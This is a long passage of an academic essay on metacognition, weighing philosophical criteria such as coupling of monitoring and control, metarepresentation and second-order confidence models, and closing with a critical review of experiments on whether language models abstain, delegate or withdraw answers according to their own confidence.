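Proust's own theory complicates the appeal to flexibility. Psychologists often distinguish a fast, automatic system of thinking, called system 1, from a slower and more deliberate system 2. According to Michaelian's review, Proust's book places procedural metacognition in system 1, whose output can be available to the whole person but which is distinctive mainly for being inflexible. This is compatible with the appeal to flexibility if the feeling arises automatically and the agent is flexible only in using it. That fits the anagram experiment, in which people could correct for a misleading feeling but apparently couldn't stop having it. But the flexibility may then come from other abilities, which procedural metacognition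 draws on but doesn't include.

### Conscious feelings

The rest of Proust's reply is that the feelings are conscious. The declining classifier presumably fails this requirement, and it isn't obvious that adding code would fix that. Sensory weighting also fails, even though a person may feel her vision becoming less clear as it gets dark. Nagel notes that this feeling and the shift towards touch and hearing have a common cause, and that the feeling plays no part in the shift. So a conscious feeling must help bring about the control, not just accompany it.

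Consciousness alone would not be enough to set metacognition apart. Proust grants that moving one's body comes with many conscious feelings, some of which resemble metacognitive ones, but excludes it because those feelings don't generally serve informational goals. The full proposal is therefore that metacognition is an agent's control, through conscious feelings, of an activity that aims at information. This excludes everything that Langland-Hassan, Carruthers and Nagel mentioned. However, a few more lines of code might let a classifier meet the other conditions, so only the consciousness condition clearly excludes it.

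The full proposal makes a lot depend on consciousness, despite evidence that unconscious signals can regulate thinking. In the comments on *How does metacognition work?*, Proust herself observes that expert typists correct their errors unconsciously and that similar mechanisms are at work in controlling cognitive actions. If a person's unconscious doubt about a memory made her search longer, most psychologists would want to call that metacognitive control, but under the full proposal it would be no more metacognitive than the program.

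There is also the question of how we could know that the monkey meets the condition. Proust offers several arguments that animals have conscious metacognitive feelings:

- Animals perform much as people do when they assess their own perception and memory.
- They weigh their certainty against rewards and risks, which arguably requires conscious feelings as a common currency.
- The brain structures involved are similar. Rats, for instance, use the same orbitofrontal areas as people, so Proust thinks it unparsimonious to suppose that only people are guided by conscious experience of a task.

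Proust adds an evolutionary argument. She draws on a view she describes as widely shared, that conscious states such as hunger, thirst and pain evolved to predict threats to the body's internal balance, and that further emotions developed later to improve control in other areas. Feelings of uncertainty could be among these later emotions.

The classifier weakens the arguments from behaviour. It would perform much like a monkey on an opt-out test, yet nobody would take this as a sign that the classifier is conscious. It also weighs certainty against cost without any feelings, since multiplying a probability by £10 puts the two on a common scale. The evolutionary argument and the similarities between brains are better evidence because they set animals apart from programs. But they would support consciousness in rats and monkeys even if nobody had tested these animals for metacognition.

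Defining metacognition as requiring conscious feelings would create a problem for researchers, such as Shea and Heyes, who hope to use metacognition as evidence of consciousness. We would have to establish that a macaque is conscious before we could say that it has metacognition, so inferring its consciousness from its metacognition would be circular. The same applies to self-awareness, if we make that part of the definition.

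Researchers can avoid the circle by describing what the macaque does without assuming consciousness, and then arguing that consciousness best explains it. This form of argument is legitimate, and Proust's case for animals largely follows it. But they will be describing the coupling of monitoring and control for an informational purpose, which the declining classifier also has. They would need some further fact about the macaque, such as the structure of its brain, to explain why the inference works for the macaque and not for the classifier.

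### Accepting the classifier

Someone who takes the coupling to be the whole of metacognition could instead accept that the classifier has a minimal form of it. Hampton's broad sense of the word already covers adaptive control of cognition by any mechanism. Nate Kornell makes this seem less strange by asking whether a judgment based on an internal cognitive cue is any more impressive than one based on another internal cue, such as hunger, or on a complicated cue in the environment. He suggests that metacognition may be like a painting by Monet, which "looks transcendent from afar" but almost ordinary close up.

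Kornell follows the psychologist Janet Metcalfe in reserving the word "metacognition" for self-reflection. He doubts that the animals have it, and he didn't conclude that simple systems do. In his view, an animal that detects its own hesitation gets the same kind of guidance as we get when we notice that an image is fuzzy. But his comparison also suits someone who prefers a looser definition. An engineer who wants to know whether a system withholds answers it would get wrong may find it useful to group the classifier that declines to answer with the monkey.

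Langland-Hassan explains that philosophers resist such a broad definition because the original goal was to understand how an organism is aware of and knows about its own mind. A definition that includes the classifier may pick out something real and useful without helping us understand that at all. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends partly on what one wants the concept for. It is a serious problem for anyone who accepts the broad definition and then treats meeting it as a sign of self-awareness.

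### Six cases under the two readings

The following table applies the requirements to the examples. The second column uses only the coupling, the third adds Proust's conditions about purpose, level and conscious feeling, and the fourth uses the evidential reading's requirement.

| System | Coupling of monitoring and control | Coupling with Proust's conditions | Representation of its own mental states |
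|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no, because it regulates nothing cognitive | no | no |
| Pupil reflex | doubtful | no | no |
| Weighting of the senses | yes | no | no |
| Bare classifier | no | no | no |
| Declining classifier | yes | no | no |
| Monkey that opts out | yes | yes, if it has conscious feelings | disputed |

The thermostat meets the coupling requirement only if we drop the word "cognitive" and count any feedback loop. The pupil reflex is a doubtful case because it responds to light, and not obviously to how well the eye is seeing. The requirement does exclude the bare classifier and every other system that carries information about its own performance without using it. But this achieves little if one more line of code is enough for such a system to meet the requirement.

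On the evidential reading, neither classifier has metacognition, because neither represents itself as believing or doubting anything. Adding or deleting the line about 0.7 makes no difference. The other simple systems fail for the same reason. The pupil reflex, for example, responds to light without representing anything as a mental state, so we can exclude it without asking whether it controls anything. Since the requirement of metarepresentation excludes all these systems without any help from the coupling, someone who accepts the evidential reading can't cite the requirement of control as what keeps metacognition from being trivial.

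A critic could try the same trick against metarepresentation by programming the classifier to print "I am not sure" whenever it declines, which would also take one line. But printing that sentence doesn't give the program a concept of being sure, just as learning to say it doesn't give a parrot one. Defenders of the evidential reading can resist the objection as long as they set a demanding standard for representing a mental state. If they accept representations without concepts, Langland-Hassan's fly-swatting example is again an objection to their view.

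A drawback of a demanding standard is that it may exclude the monkey. Carruthers and Williams accept this because they think opting out in animals is better explained without metacognition. A monkey may be far cleverer and more flexible than the classifier, but that doesn't show that it represents its own uncertainty. Proust's conditions let us distinguish the monkey from the classifier only if we already have good reason to think that the monkey's feelings are conscious and guide what it does.

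## Proposals between the two readings

A system needs far more to think "I am not sure" than to withhold answers, which a line of code can do. Since about 2014, philosophers and psychologists have looked for a basis for metacognition between these two. Most of their proposals require a system to represent or evaluate itself in some way, but not to have concepts of mental states.

### Reward prediction errors

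Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, defines metarepresentation without mentioning concepts. On this definition, a state is a metarepresentation if its correctness depends on the content of another representation. The definition uses the difference between talking about a representation's content, as when someone complains that a road sign gives the wrong distance to Leeds, and talking only about its other properties, as when she remarks that the sign is rusty.

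Shea argues that a well-studied signal in the brain passes this test. The reward prediction error is

δ = r − V,

where r is the reward an animal receives for an action and V is the reward it expected. The animal then revises its expectation to V + αδ, where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose that a rat expects 4 drops of water from pressing a lever and gets 6. The error is +2 and, with a learning rate of 0.25, the new expectation is 4.5. If the next press also yields 6 drops, the error is 1.5 and the expectation rises to 4.875. As the rat continues to receive 6 drops, its expectation approaches 6 and the error approaches zero.

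Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found signals of this kind in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. The neurons fired more when juice arrived unexpectedly. In monkeys that had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, the neurons responded to the cue instead of the juice, and fired less if the juice didn't arrive. Explaining the response to the cue requires a fuller version of the formula that includes future rewards. Starkweather and Uchida cite supporting experiments in rats and mice.

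According to Shea, an error of +2 both indicates that the expectation was 2 drops too low and directs the system to raise it. One could object that the signal indicates only that the lever has just delivered more than usual, which is a fact about the lever. The two interpretations are ordinarily hard to separate, because the expectation is roughly an average of past rewards. But suppose that random noise in the rat's brain raises its expectation from 4 drops to 8, and the lever then delivers 6. The lever has delivered more than usual, yet the error is −2, and the rat lowers its expectation to 7.5. This is the right correction for an expectation that is too high. If the signal were about the lever, it would be false, and it would be hard to explain why responding to it helps the rat.

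### How use gives a signal its content

The argument relies on what the brain does with the signal. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, explain the underlying theory, in which a signal's function determines what it represents. A sender produces a signal and a receiver acts on it. Evolution, learning or design has shaped both to bring about some result, but the result also depends on a state of affairs that the receiver cannot detect directly. If the receiver does better by responding to the signal than by ignoring it, the signal must correspond in some way to that state of affairs, and this correspondence is its content. In the rat, the receiver is the process that revises expectations, and the state of affairs is how far off the current expectation is.

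Pain and Mann extend Shea's conclusion to predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and sends error signals to higher levels when the predictions are wrong. If the theory is true, which they do not regard as settled, metarepresentations occur throughout perception and action. They also consider the objection that a metarepresentation can't come before the representation it is about, whereas the error signals seem to make the brain's models accurate in the first place. They answer that keeping a representation accurate is different from giving it content, so the models would still be representations without the error signals.

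If use fixes content, then control is part of what makes the error signal a metarepresentation, not a symptom of its being one. Suppose some neurons computed r − V but nothing had ever used the result. Their firing would correlate with the error in the rat's expectation, but on this theory it would not represent that error. The same applies to the system in Nelson and Narens's diagram whose upper component receives information and can do nothing with it. Someone who combines the evidential reading with this theory of content therefore has to agree with the constitutive reading that such a system lacks metacognition, unless it has some other use for the information. Opting out could still be evidence of metarepresentation, since it is a visible sign that an animal uses a signal this way internally.

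This consequence has two limits. First, a system might use an estimate of its own success only to report it, as Hart's subjects did, and reporting could give the estimate content without changing how the system thinks. Second, some theories of content rely less on use. Pain and Mann themselves hold that the brain's models represent the world by resembling its structure, and they apply the function-based account only to the signals that pass between models. A defender of the evidential reading who thinks that we represent our own minds by resemblance can still treat control as only evidence.

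In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) define metacognition as control that uses a representation of some property of a cognitive process. Control that relies only on representations of rewards or goals doesn't qualify. In their example, the average firing rate of a group of visual neurons represents the length of a line, and the spread of firing rates across the group carries information about how reliable that representation is. If the brain uses the spread to determine how much influence the representation has, the spread counts as a metacognitive representation. The coupling is therefore necessary for metacognition, and it also turns information about a process into a representation of it.

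### Simple learners that qualify

A program that learns which of two slot machines pays better needs to store only two numbers, one for each machine. After each play, it subtracts the machine's stored number from the payout and adds a fraction of the difference to that number. The difference has the function of correcting an expectation, because the programmer designed it to do so, and Pain and Mann include design among the processes that confer functions. The program therefore has metarepresentations by Shea's criterion. A thermostat still does not meet the criterion, because its error signal changes the room rather than a representation.

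Shea notes that prediction errors may occur even in insects. Shea and colleagues accept that simple reinforcement learning could be enough for the basic kind of metacognition they attribute to animals. Their definition also covers the weighting of the senses, which Nagel thought no one would count as metacognition. So the triviality objection applies to Shea's criterion as well as to coupling.

Shea's account of what the error signal represents is persuasive, but it gives us little reason to think that a rat is aware of its own mind. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, describes Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. The rat has an expectation, and a signal in its brain represents that expectation as too low, but the rat need not know that it expects anything.

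Proust could not adopt Shea's argument without giving up part of her own view, which is that noetic feelings represent properties of the "cognitive vehicle", the neural process that carries a thought, and are therefore not metarepresentations. Langland-Hassan objects that Proust's accumulator model describes a computation, which something other than neurons could carry out. If so, it would be a mistake to think the second level represents neural properties rather than the content of the states it evaluates. This objection has some force, although Proust could reply that the speed of a process or the gap between two counters is neither a neural property nor the content of a thought.

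Shea and colleagues reserve a more demanding kind of metacognition for people. They suggest that conscious, reportable confidence exists mainly to help people coordinate with each other. Two people trying to make out a faint image decide better together if each can tell the other how sure she is, because they can then give more weight to the more confident observer. One person's monitoring changes the other's decision, so the coupling here runs between two minds. Two programs could exchange probabilities in the same way. But Shea and colleagues also expect people to work out what a feeling means and what to do about it, and to teach each other, none of which is needed to exchange probabilities. For example, someone who runs out of animals to name may have learned from others to go through farm animals and then pets.

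In a later paper, *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea gives feelings a similar intermediate role in reasoning. When someone draws a conclusion, her premises cause it, and she also appreciates that it follows from them. Shea identifies this appreciation with an epistemic feeling, which the reasoner can have without a belief about her own inference.

### Metacognition without a model of the mind

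In 2022 Carruthers and Williams divided metacognition into a model-based and a model-free form. In the model-based form, a creature uses at least a simplified model of its own mind, while in the model-free form it represents some mental state or process of its own without such a model. The terms come from research on learning, where the slot-machine program counts as a model-free learner because it stores an expected payout for each machine and nothing about how the machines work.

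Carruthers and Williams argue that research on human metacognition has always concerned the model-based form. They think opt-out tests give no evidence of that form in animals, because human confidence judgments and the behaviour measured in such tests do not seem to draw on the same mental resources. But they defend two claims about model-free metacognition in animals. The first is that curiosity, interest and the signals produced by a failed memory search involve representations with the content *unknown*. The second, about mental effort, is that an animal deciding whether to concentrate on something relies on a signal whose strength represents how heavily it is already using its capacity for attention and control.

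This is a considerable change, since Carruthers (2018) and Carruthers and Williams (2019) had argued against treating curiosity as metacognitive. In their later position, metacognition still consists in representation, so coupling is not part of the definition. Yet the effort signal is of interest because decisions depend on it. A monkey that is already tracking several objects may decline a further task because the signal is high. If the signal had no effect on what the monkey did, it would be hard to say why it represented effort and not, for instance, the level of activity in some group of neurons.

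Under undemanding versions of both claims, simple systems count as metacognitive. When a library's catalogue program finds no entry for a title, it returns a value meaning that there is no record, and it may then search another library's catalogue. A laptop measures its processor use and postpones a backup when the figure passes 90 per cent. Carruthers and Williams could reply that neither machine has a mind, so the values do not represent mental states. This reply excludes the machines, but it depends on a prior judgment about which systems have minds, and the distinction between model-free and model-based metacognition doesn't provide one.

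### Shaping one's own mind

The self-mindshaping view of 2020 is an alternative to both attributivism and evaluativism. It is named after an approach to social life developed by the philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki. On that approach, people understand each other mainly by making everyone's behaviour easier to predict, rather than by detecting hidden mental states. They do this by teaching and enforcing shared norms, imitating one another and holding one another to expectations. For example, telling a child that she doesn't really believe in ghosts may be less a description of her than a way to get her to sleep with the light off.

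We can apply the same methods to ourselves. Suppose a student tells her study group, "I don't know this chapter." According to an attributivist, she has identified a gap in her knowledge and reported it. According to the self-mindshaping view, she has also committed herself to rereading the chapter and not speaking confidently about it, and the others can object if she does otherwise. Similarly, saying "I believe that the shop is shut" commits her to acting as if it is shut. This self-regulation uses the same abilities we use in dealing with other people, as attributivists say of metacognition, but it is tied to mental action, as evaluativists say. It typically uses concepts, though it need not involve whole propositions about one's mental states.

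Self-mindshaping requires control, since to shape a mind is to regulate it. The role of monitoring is less clear. If the student talks herself into believing that she knows the chapter, she may sincerely act on that commitment even though it carries no information about how she will do in the exam. Self-mindshaping can therefore occur without the coupling of monitoring and control, if a person can commit herself without assessing how her thinking is going. It becomes part of that coupling when the commitment responds to evidence, such as a practice question the student couldn't answer.

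The view excludes catalogues and slot-machine programs because they don't take part in any practice of holding one another to norms. It also excludes monkeys and one-year-old infants, at least from this form of metacognition. Its defenders conclude only that shaping is a distinct kind of metacognition, and don't claim to have shown that it is the primary form. This leaves room for evaluation in creatures without norms. But because the view answers the triviality objection only for language users, it helps little in deciding whether rats have metacognition.

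### Judging difficulty as a part of self-knowledge

Langland-Hassan treats a monkey's ability to judge difficulty as one component of human self-knowledge, rather than looking for a weak form of metacognition. He proposes a rule for moving from the difficulty of a question to the belief that one doesn't know the answer. This rule supplements the philosopher Alex Byrne's version of Evans's idea, which is roughly "if p, believe that you believe that p". Someone who finds that it is raining can follow Byrne's rule without observing her own mind, or even knowing that she has made an inference.

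Langland-Hassan's rule should apply to the difficulty that remains after a person has tried to answer, since a long division may be very difficult and still end in an answer that she knows to be right. She also can't use difficulty to recognize her ignorance when a wrong answer comes easily. Asked for the capital of Australia, she might think of Sydney at once. Byrne's rule then gives her a true belief about what she believes, but she can't learn from either rule that she doesn't know the capital.

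On this proposal, monitoring and control of the kind that monkeys show are evidence of a component of metacognition, but not evidence that the rest is present. Simple systems may have something like this component, but that doesn't make metacognition trivial, because metacognition also requires the concept of knowledge or uncertainty.

Proust resists the merger because she considers procedural metacognition and self-attribution to be separate capacities. She says that self-attribution lets people hold back from acting on impulse and reject what conflicts with their values. Langland-Hassan answers that a strong competing desire can restrain an impulse without any thought about the mind. His own account also leaves unclear what self-attribution adds, since applying the concept of uncertainty may change little about what a creature can do.

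### A separate source of confidence

Psychologists have approached the middle ground by asking how confidence is related to the decision it concerns. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare three mathematical models. In each, a person judges whether something, such as a patch of dots, is moving left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). Her impression X varies around d with standard deviation σ, and she answers "right" if X is above zero. If both directions are equally common, the probability that the dots are moving right is

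P(right | X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X/σ²)).

In the first-order model, the same impression determines both her answer and her confidence. If σ is 1 and X is 0.5, she answers "right" with a confidence of 0.73. Her confidence can never fall below 0.5, because an impression that favoured "left" would have made her answer "left". So she can feel that she is guessing but can't realise she has just made a mistake.

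People do catch their own mistakes, often immediately. In the postdecisional model, they can do so because evidence keeps arriving after they answer. If a further impression of −1.3 follows the original 0.5, the total is −0.8. The probability that the dots are moving right drops to 0.17, and she can change her mind.

The second-order model separates the two sources of information. One impression, X_act, produces the answer, while another, X_conf, feeds into confidence. They are usually correlated, but the process that estimates confidence has no direct access to X_act. It has to infer how the decision went from X_conf and from the answer itself, just as the person might judge a colleague's answer after glancing at the dots herself. By Bayes' theorem,

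P(right | X_conf, answer) ∝ P(right | X_conf) × P(answer | X_conf, right).

Suppose both impressions have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. If X_conf is 0, it favours neither direction, but she would still answer "right" 69 per cent of the time if the dots were moving right and 31 per cent if they were moving left. So her answer of "right" gives her a confidence of 0.69. If X_conf is −0.8, that impression alone would put the probability of "right" at 0.17. Her answer raises it to 0.41, which is still low enough for her to suspect a mistake.

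The models make different predictions:

| Model | Confidence in wrong answers falls as the task gets easier | People detect their own errors | Giving an answer changes confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | yes | no | no |
| Postdecisional | yes | yes | no |
| Second-order | yes | yes | yes |

All three models predict the pattern in Lak and colleagues' rats, which waited less after wrong answers on easier mixtures, so that pattern cannot show that the rats evaluated their decisions separately. The effects of inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex are more informative, and Fleming and Daw cite a similar result in monkeys. When Komura and colleagues inactivated neurons in the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, the monkeys opted out more often but judged motion as accurately as before.

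Only the second-order model predicts that people learn something from their own answers. Siedlecka and colleagues asked people whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when people gave them after answering than before. But the later ratings also allowed more time for thought, which could produce the same result in the postdecisional model. Fleming and colleagues found more direct evidence by magnetically stimulating the premotor cortex, which prepares movements. People became more confident when the stimulation matched the action they chose and less confident in correct answers when it did not, while their accuracy stayed the same. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* also describes experiments in which some features of a stimulus accounted for differences in decisions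 and others for differences in the quality of confidence judgments.

A separately computed evaluation is thus a requirement that experiments can test, and it does not depend on concepts. It would exclude the payoff learner, despite its coupling, because the learner uses a single impression both to choose a lever and to decide whether to decline. It would exclude the declining classifier for the same reason. The requirement does not include coupling, so a system could meet it and do nothing with its confidence. Fleming and Daw treat the computation of confidence as monitoring, possibly distinct from the processes of control, though they expect people to use the result when deciding whether to correct an answer or think for longer.

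The requirement is an odd criterion for metacognition, however, because a person whose confidence drew on exactly the evidence behind her decision would fail it, even though she would have the best possible access to that evidence. She would fail because the second-order model becomes the first-order one when the two impressions are always identical. The more closely the two impressions are correlated, the harder it is for a person to notice her errors. Independent information about the dots helps her evaluate her decision, but it doesn't give her better knowledge of her own mind.

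Independent checks are also common in simple machines. A supermarket's self-service till identifies an item by its barcode and then weighs it. If the weight is wrong for that item, the till stops and alerts an assistant. Nobody would credit the till with metacognition, even though it checks its earlier identification against a separate source of information, detects errors and acts on the result.

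One could also require the system to have a model of its own reliability. The second-order model includes one, because the person has to assume something about how noisy her impressions are. If she takes the standard deviation of X_act to be 1 when it is 2, she will expect to be right 84 per cent of the time but will be right only 69 per cent of the time. She is then wrong about herself as well as about the dots. Fleming argues in a later review that confidence in one's own decisions depends on models of the world and of one's own cognitive system, either of which may be inaccurate. O'Neill (2025) suggests that people consult such a self-model by asking what would happen in other circumstances, for example whether they could perceive a stimulus if it appeared again.

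A self-model brings the requirement close to Carruthers and Williams's model-based metacognition, but a simple self-model is again easy to build. An engineer could give the till an estimate of how often its scanner misreads a barcode and have it update the estimate whenever an assistant corrects it. The model would have to be richer to exclude the till, perhaps covering how memory, perception and attention affect one another. The mathematics doesn't determine how rich the model must be. It also doesn't establish that an animal whose behaviour fits the second-order model has a model of itself, since Fleming and Daw describe what an ideal observer would compute without specifying the mechanism.

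The presence of a separate evaluator may not establish what an animal's estimate is about. *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, a 2024 simulation study, modelled individuals that estimate their own chance of success. It acknowledges that the results would probably be the same if they estimated the reward from the task instead, which would be "less clearly metacognition". A separate evaluator could likewise be estimating either quantity. Shea's criterion would distinguish the two possibilities by how the animal uses the estimate. If the estimate leads the animal to revise an earlier judgment, that is some reason to think the estimate concerns that judgment.

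## Experiments on whether language models act on their own confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token it could produce next. When it answers a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the labels "1" to "4" indicate how strongly it favours each option, so an experimenter can get a measure of confidence without asking the model. The experimenter can also ask the model how sure it is, or change the numbers inside it while it runs. Monitoring and control are therefore much easier to measure separately in language models than in monkeys, although many of the experiments are still opt-out tests.

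### Abstaining from multiple-choice questions

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, ran an experiment in four phases. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain, and got 63.7 per cent right. To correct for overconfidence, the researchers divided the model's scores for the options by 4.1 before using the softmax function to turn them into probabilities. They then took the probability of the label it chose as its confidence. If the four scores were 6, 2, 1 and 0, for example, the correction would lower the top probability from 97 to 53 per cent. It does not change the order of the options.

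In the second phase the model could choose "5" to abstain. It did so on 56.6 per cent of the questions and got 69.1 per cent of the others right. It abstained more often on questions where its confidence had been low in the first phase. The researchers described this relationship with the curve

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((C − T)/τ)),

where C is the earlier confidence, T is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer and abstain, and τ measures how gradual the change is. They put T at about 0.77 and τ at about 0.2. On these figures, GPT-4o would abstain 34 per cent of the time when its confidence was 0.9 and 86 per cent of the time when it was 0.4. The threshold is less certain than the slope, since the coefficients that the researchers report for a regression on confidence alone put it at about 0.56.

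The confidence scores came from a phase with no option to abstain, so that option cannot have influenced them. They also predicted abstention far better than several other measures did, including how hard the question was and how easily a search of Wikipedia turned up relevant text. But confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, and accuracy rose by only about five percentage points, a small gain for abstaining on more than half the questions.

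The instructions for the second phase make the result harder to interpret. They said that some questions might have no correct option, and told the model to choose "5" if none was clearly correct. Choosing "5" could therefore mean "none of the above", which is a judgment about the options rather than the model's own knowledge. The label "5" also competes directly with the other four, much as declining competes with the ordinary responses in Smith and colleagues' 2008 model of animal behaviour.

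The fourth phase avoids the first of these problems. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to estimate silently the probability that its answer was correct, to answer if the estimate was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to output "5" to ask for advice. They varied the threshold from 0 to 100 per cent. The model abstained more often when the threshold was higher and when its confidence in the first phase had been lower, and the two effects were about equally strong. In percentages, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer and abstain was roughly

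1.8 × confidence − 97.6.

A model that was 80 per cent confident and followed the instruction exactly would answer under any threshold below 80, but GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of 46. It was much more cautious than the instruction required, though both its confidence and the instruction affected what it did. A sentence in ordinary English was enough to change the threshold, whereas in the declining classifier a programmer had to write the line that compared the top probability with 0.7.

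The effect depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. The instruction that worked for GPT-4o hardly ever made Google's Gemma 3 27B abstain. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100 per cent. Gemma's confidence then predicted when it abstained at other thresholds, and the same was true of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. If the coupling is a disposition, Gemma may have had it all along and needed the right instruction to show it. An experimenter who had tried only the original wording would have concluded that Gemma had little control.

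### Changing the model's confidence from inside

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering to test whether confidence affects abstention or is only correlated with it. They worked with Gemma's activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer of the network. They averaged the activations over 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 questions on which it only slightly preferred an answer. They then added this difference to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model processed 500 other questions.

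Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 per cent of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent. The researchers estimated that 67 per cent of the effect came from a shift in confidence from abstaining towards the answers, and 26 per cent from a change in how confidence was related to the decision.

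There is a difficulty with the first figure. To choose the questions for steering, Kumaran and colleagues used the margin

m = confidence in the best answer − confidence in abstaining,

where "confidence in abstaining" is the probability of the label "5". Gemma always output its most probable label, so it abstained whenever m was below zero. The shift in confidence that supposedly explains the effect is simply the change in m. Suppose that Gemma gives its best answer a probability of 0.37 and "5" a probability of 0.25. It answers, because m is 0.12. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.30 and 0.33, m becomes −0.03 and Gemma abstains. To say that it abstained because m fell is close to saying that it abstained because "5" became the most probable label. Any intervention that made "5" more probable would show the same pattern, including one that had nothing to do with how well the model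 was doing.

The steering may still have acted on confidence in the relevant sense. The two groups of questions differed more in the model's confidence in its answer (0.64 against 0.29) than in its confidence in abstaining (0.12 against 0.27). But the five probabilities must add up to one, so these differences are not independent. A better test would take activations from the first phase, in which there was no "5" to favour, and see whether adding them changed abstention in the second. Kumaran and colleagues took them from the second phase on the grounds that steering works best when the activations come from the situation where they will be used. That is a reasonable way to get a strong effect, but it makes the effect harder to interpret. The experiment shows that something in Gemma's activations controls whether it abstains, but it is weaker evidence that this is an estimate of its chance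 of being right.

### What the model reports about its confidence

In a separate run, the researchers also asked each model directly for its confidence. They showed it a question with the answer it had given and asked it to choose one of ten descriptions, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the corrected probabilities did. But in all four models, the ratings and the probabilities each helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the other.

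Kumaran and colleagues suggest that abstention depends partly on a separate evaluation of the answer, as in Fleming and Daw's second-order model, though they say that the results don't establish this. A simpler possibility is that the two measures are noisy readings of a single internal estimate. Each would then still help predict abstention, just as two unreliable thermometers give a better idea of a room's temperature than one. In Gemma, the activations just before the answer predicted both measures, and once the researchers had accounted for those activations, neither measure helped predict the other. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' proposal that the measures only partly reflect a richer internal state.

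It is also unclear whether the ratings are about the model itself. The question says that the model gave the answer earlier, but a model could rate the answer the same way if another model had given it. Comparing ratings of the same answer when it is described as the model's own and when it is described as another model's would show whether ownership makes any difference.

### Handing a question to a teammate

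Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, distrusted such reports because a model trained on human writing can produce convincing introspective sentences by imitation. He adapted the animal experiments into two games. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate did on earlier questions, then chooses whether to answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate. The goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. Ackerman compared these choices with the model's performance when it had to answer every question.

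Many of the models delegated more often on questions they had got wrong, and recent models generally did this better than older ones. Ackerman controlled for each question's topic, length and similar features to test whether the models were relying on more than signs of difficulty in the question. The remaining correlation between being right and choosing to answer never exceeded 0.3. When he used the spread of the model's probabilities over the answer options instead of correctness, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best case. This second measure is fairer to a model that acts sensibly on a poor estimate of whether it is right.

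Obvious features of the questions often mattered at least as much, and some misled the models. Several delegated more often when a question called for a number, although they were better than average at such questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models, especially OpenAI's, were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. As with the monkeys, poor choices about when to decline may therefore reflect a strong preference for answering rather than a lack of information.

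The game also addresses one of Hampton's alternative explanations. If a model can output either an answer or a request to delegate, it may delegate only because a weak answer loses out to the request. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model chose between answering and delegating but never gave an answer, and models could still succeed. This is equivalent to making a monkey decide before it sees the test. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment has no such version.

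Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, concerns what a model would answer, not how likely it is to be right. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its earlier answer. It is told, truly or not, that the answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. Because small changes in wording can change a model's answer, Ackerman compared the result with a version in which the model was told that its earlier response had been lost. If a model changed 20 per cent of its answers in that version and 60 per cent in the game, it would have made half of the possible improvement, since (60 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5.

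A model could also change its answers by choosing at random, picking something implausible or adding noise to its choice. Ackerman found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 showed patterns that none of these strategies explained. When these models changed their answers, they tended to switch to what had been their second choice. This suggests that they worked out what they would have said and avoided it. But they could instead have reasoned that the obvious answer must be wrong, without considering whose answer it was. Telling a model that another student's answer was wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

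### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, set out to test the coupling that Nelson and Narens described. The battery has 524 questions in six groups, covering subjects such as learning, attention and social understanding, and Cacioli gave it to 20 models. In five of the groups, the model answers and then says whether it wants to keep or withdraw the answer, and whether it would bet on it. The main measure is the withdraw delta,

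Δ = P(withdraw | wrong answer) − P(withdraw | right answer).

A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones has a delta of 40 percentage points. One that withdraws everything has a delta of zero, and so does one that keeps everything. In the sixth group, the model decides beforehand whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. The results for five of the models show how much they varied:

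| Model | Average withdraw delta, in percentage points | Share of questions answered directly in the sixth group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +39.4 | 98.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +31.6 | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | +27.9 | 98.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +10.9 | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 | at least 97% |

Unlike all of these models, DeepSeek R1 answered almost every scored question correctly and then withdrew between 91 and 99 per cent of its answers.

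The deltas are less precise than they look, because accurate models make few mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of 93 points in one group of 88 questions, but it got only two of them wrong and withdrew both answers. If it had kept one, its delta for that group would have been 43 points, and its average over the five groups would have fallen from about 39 to 29. Cacioli also gave each question only once. Moving the cut-offs between model types by five points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models.

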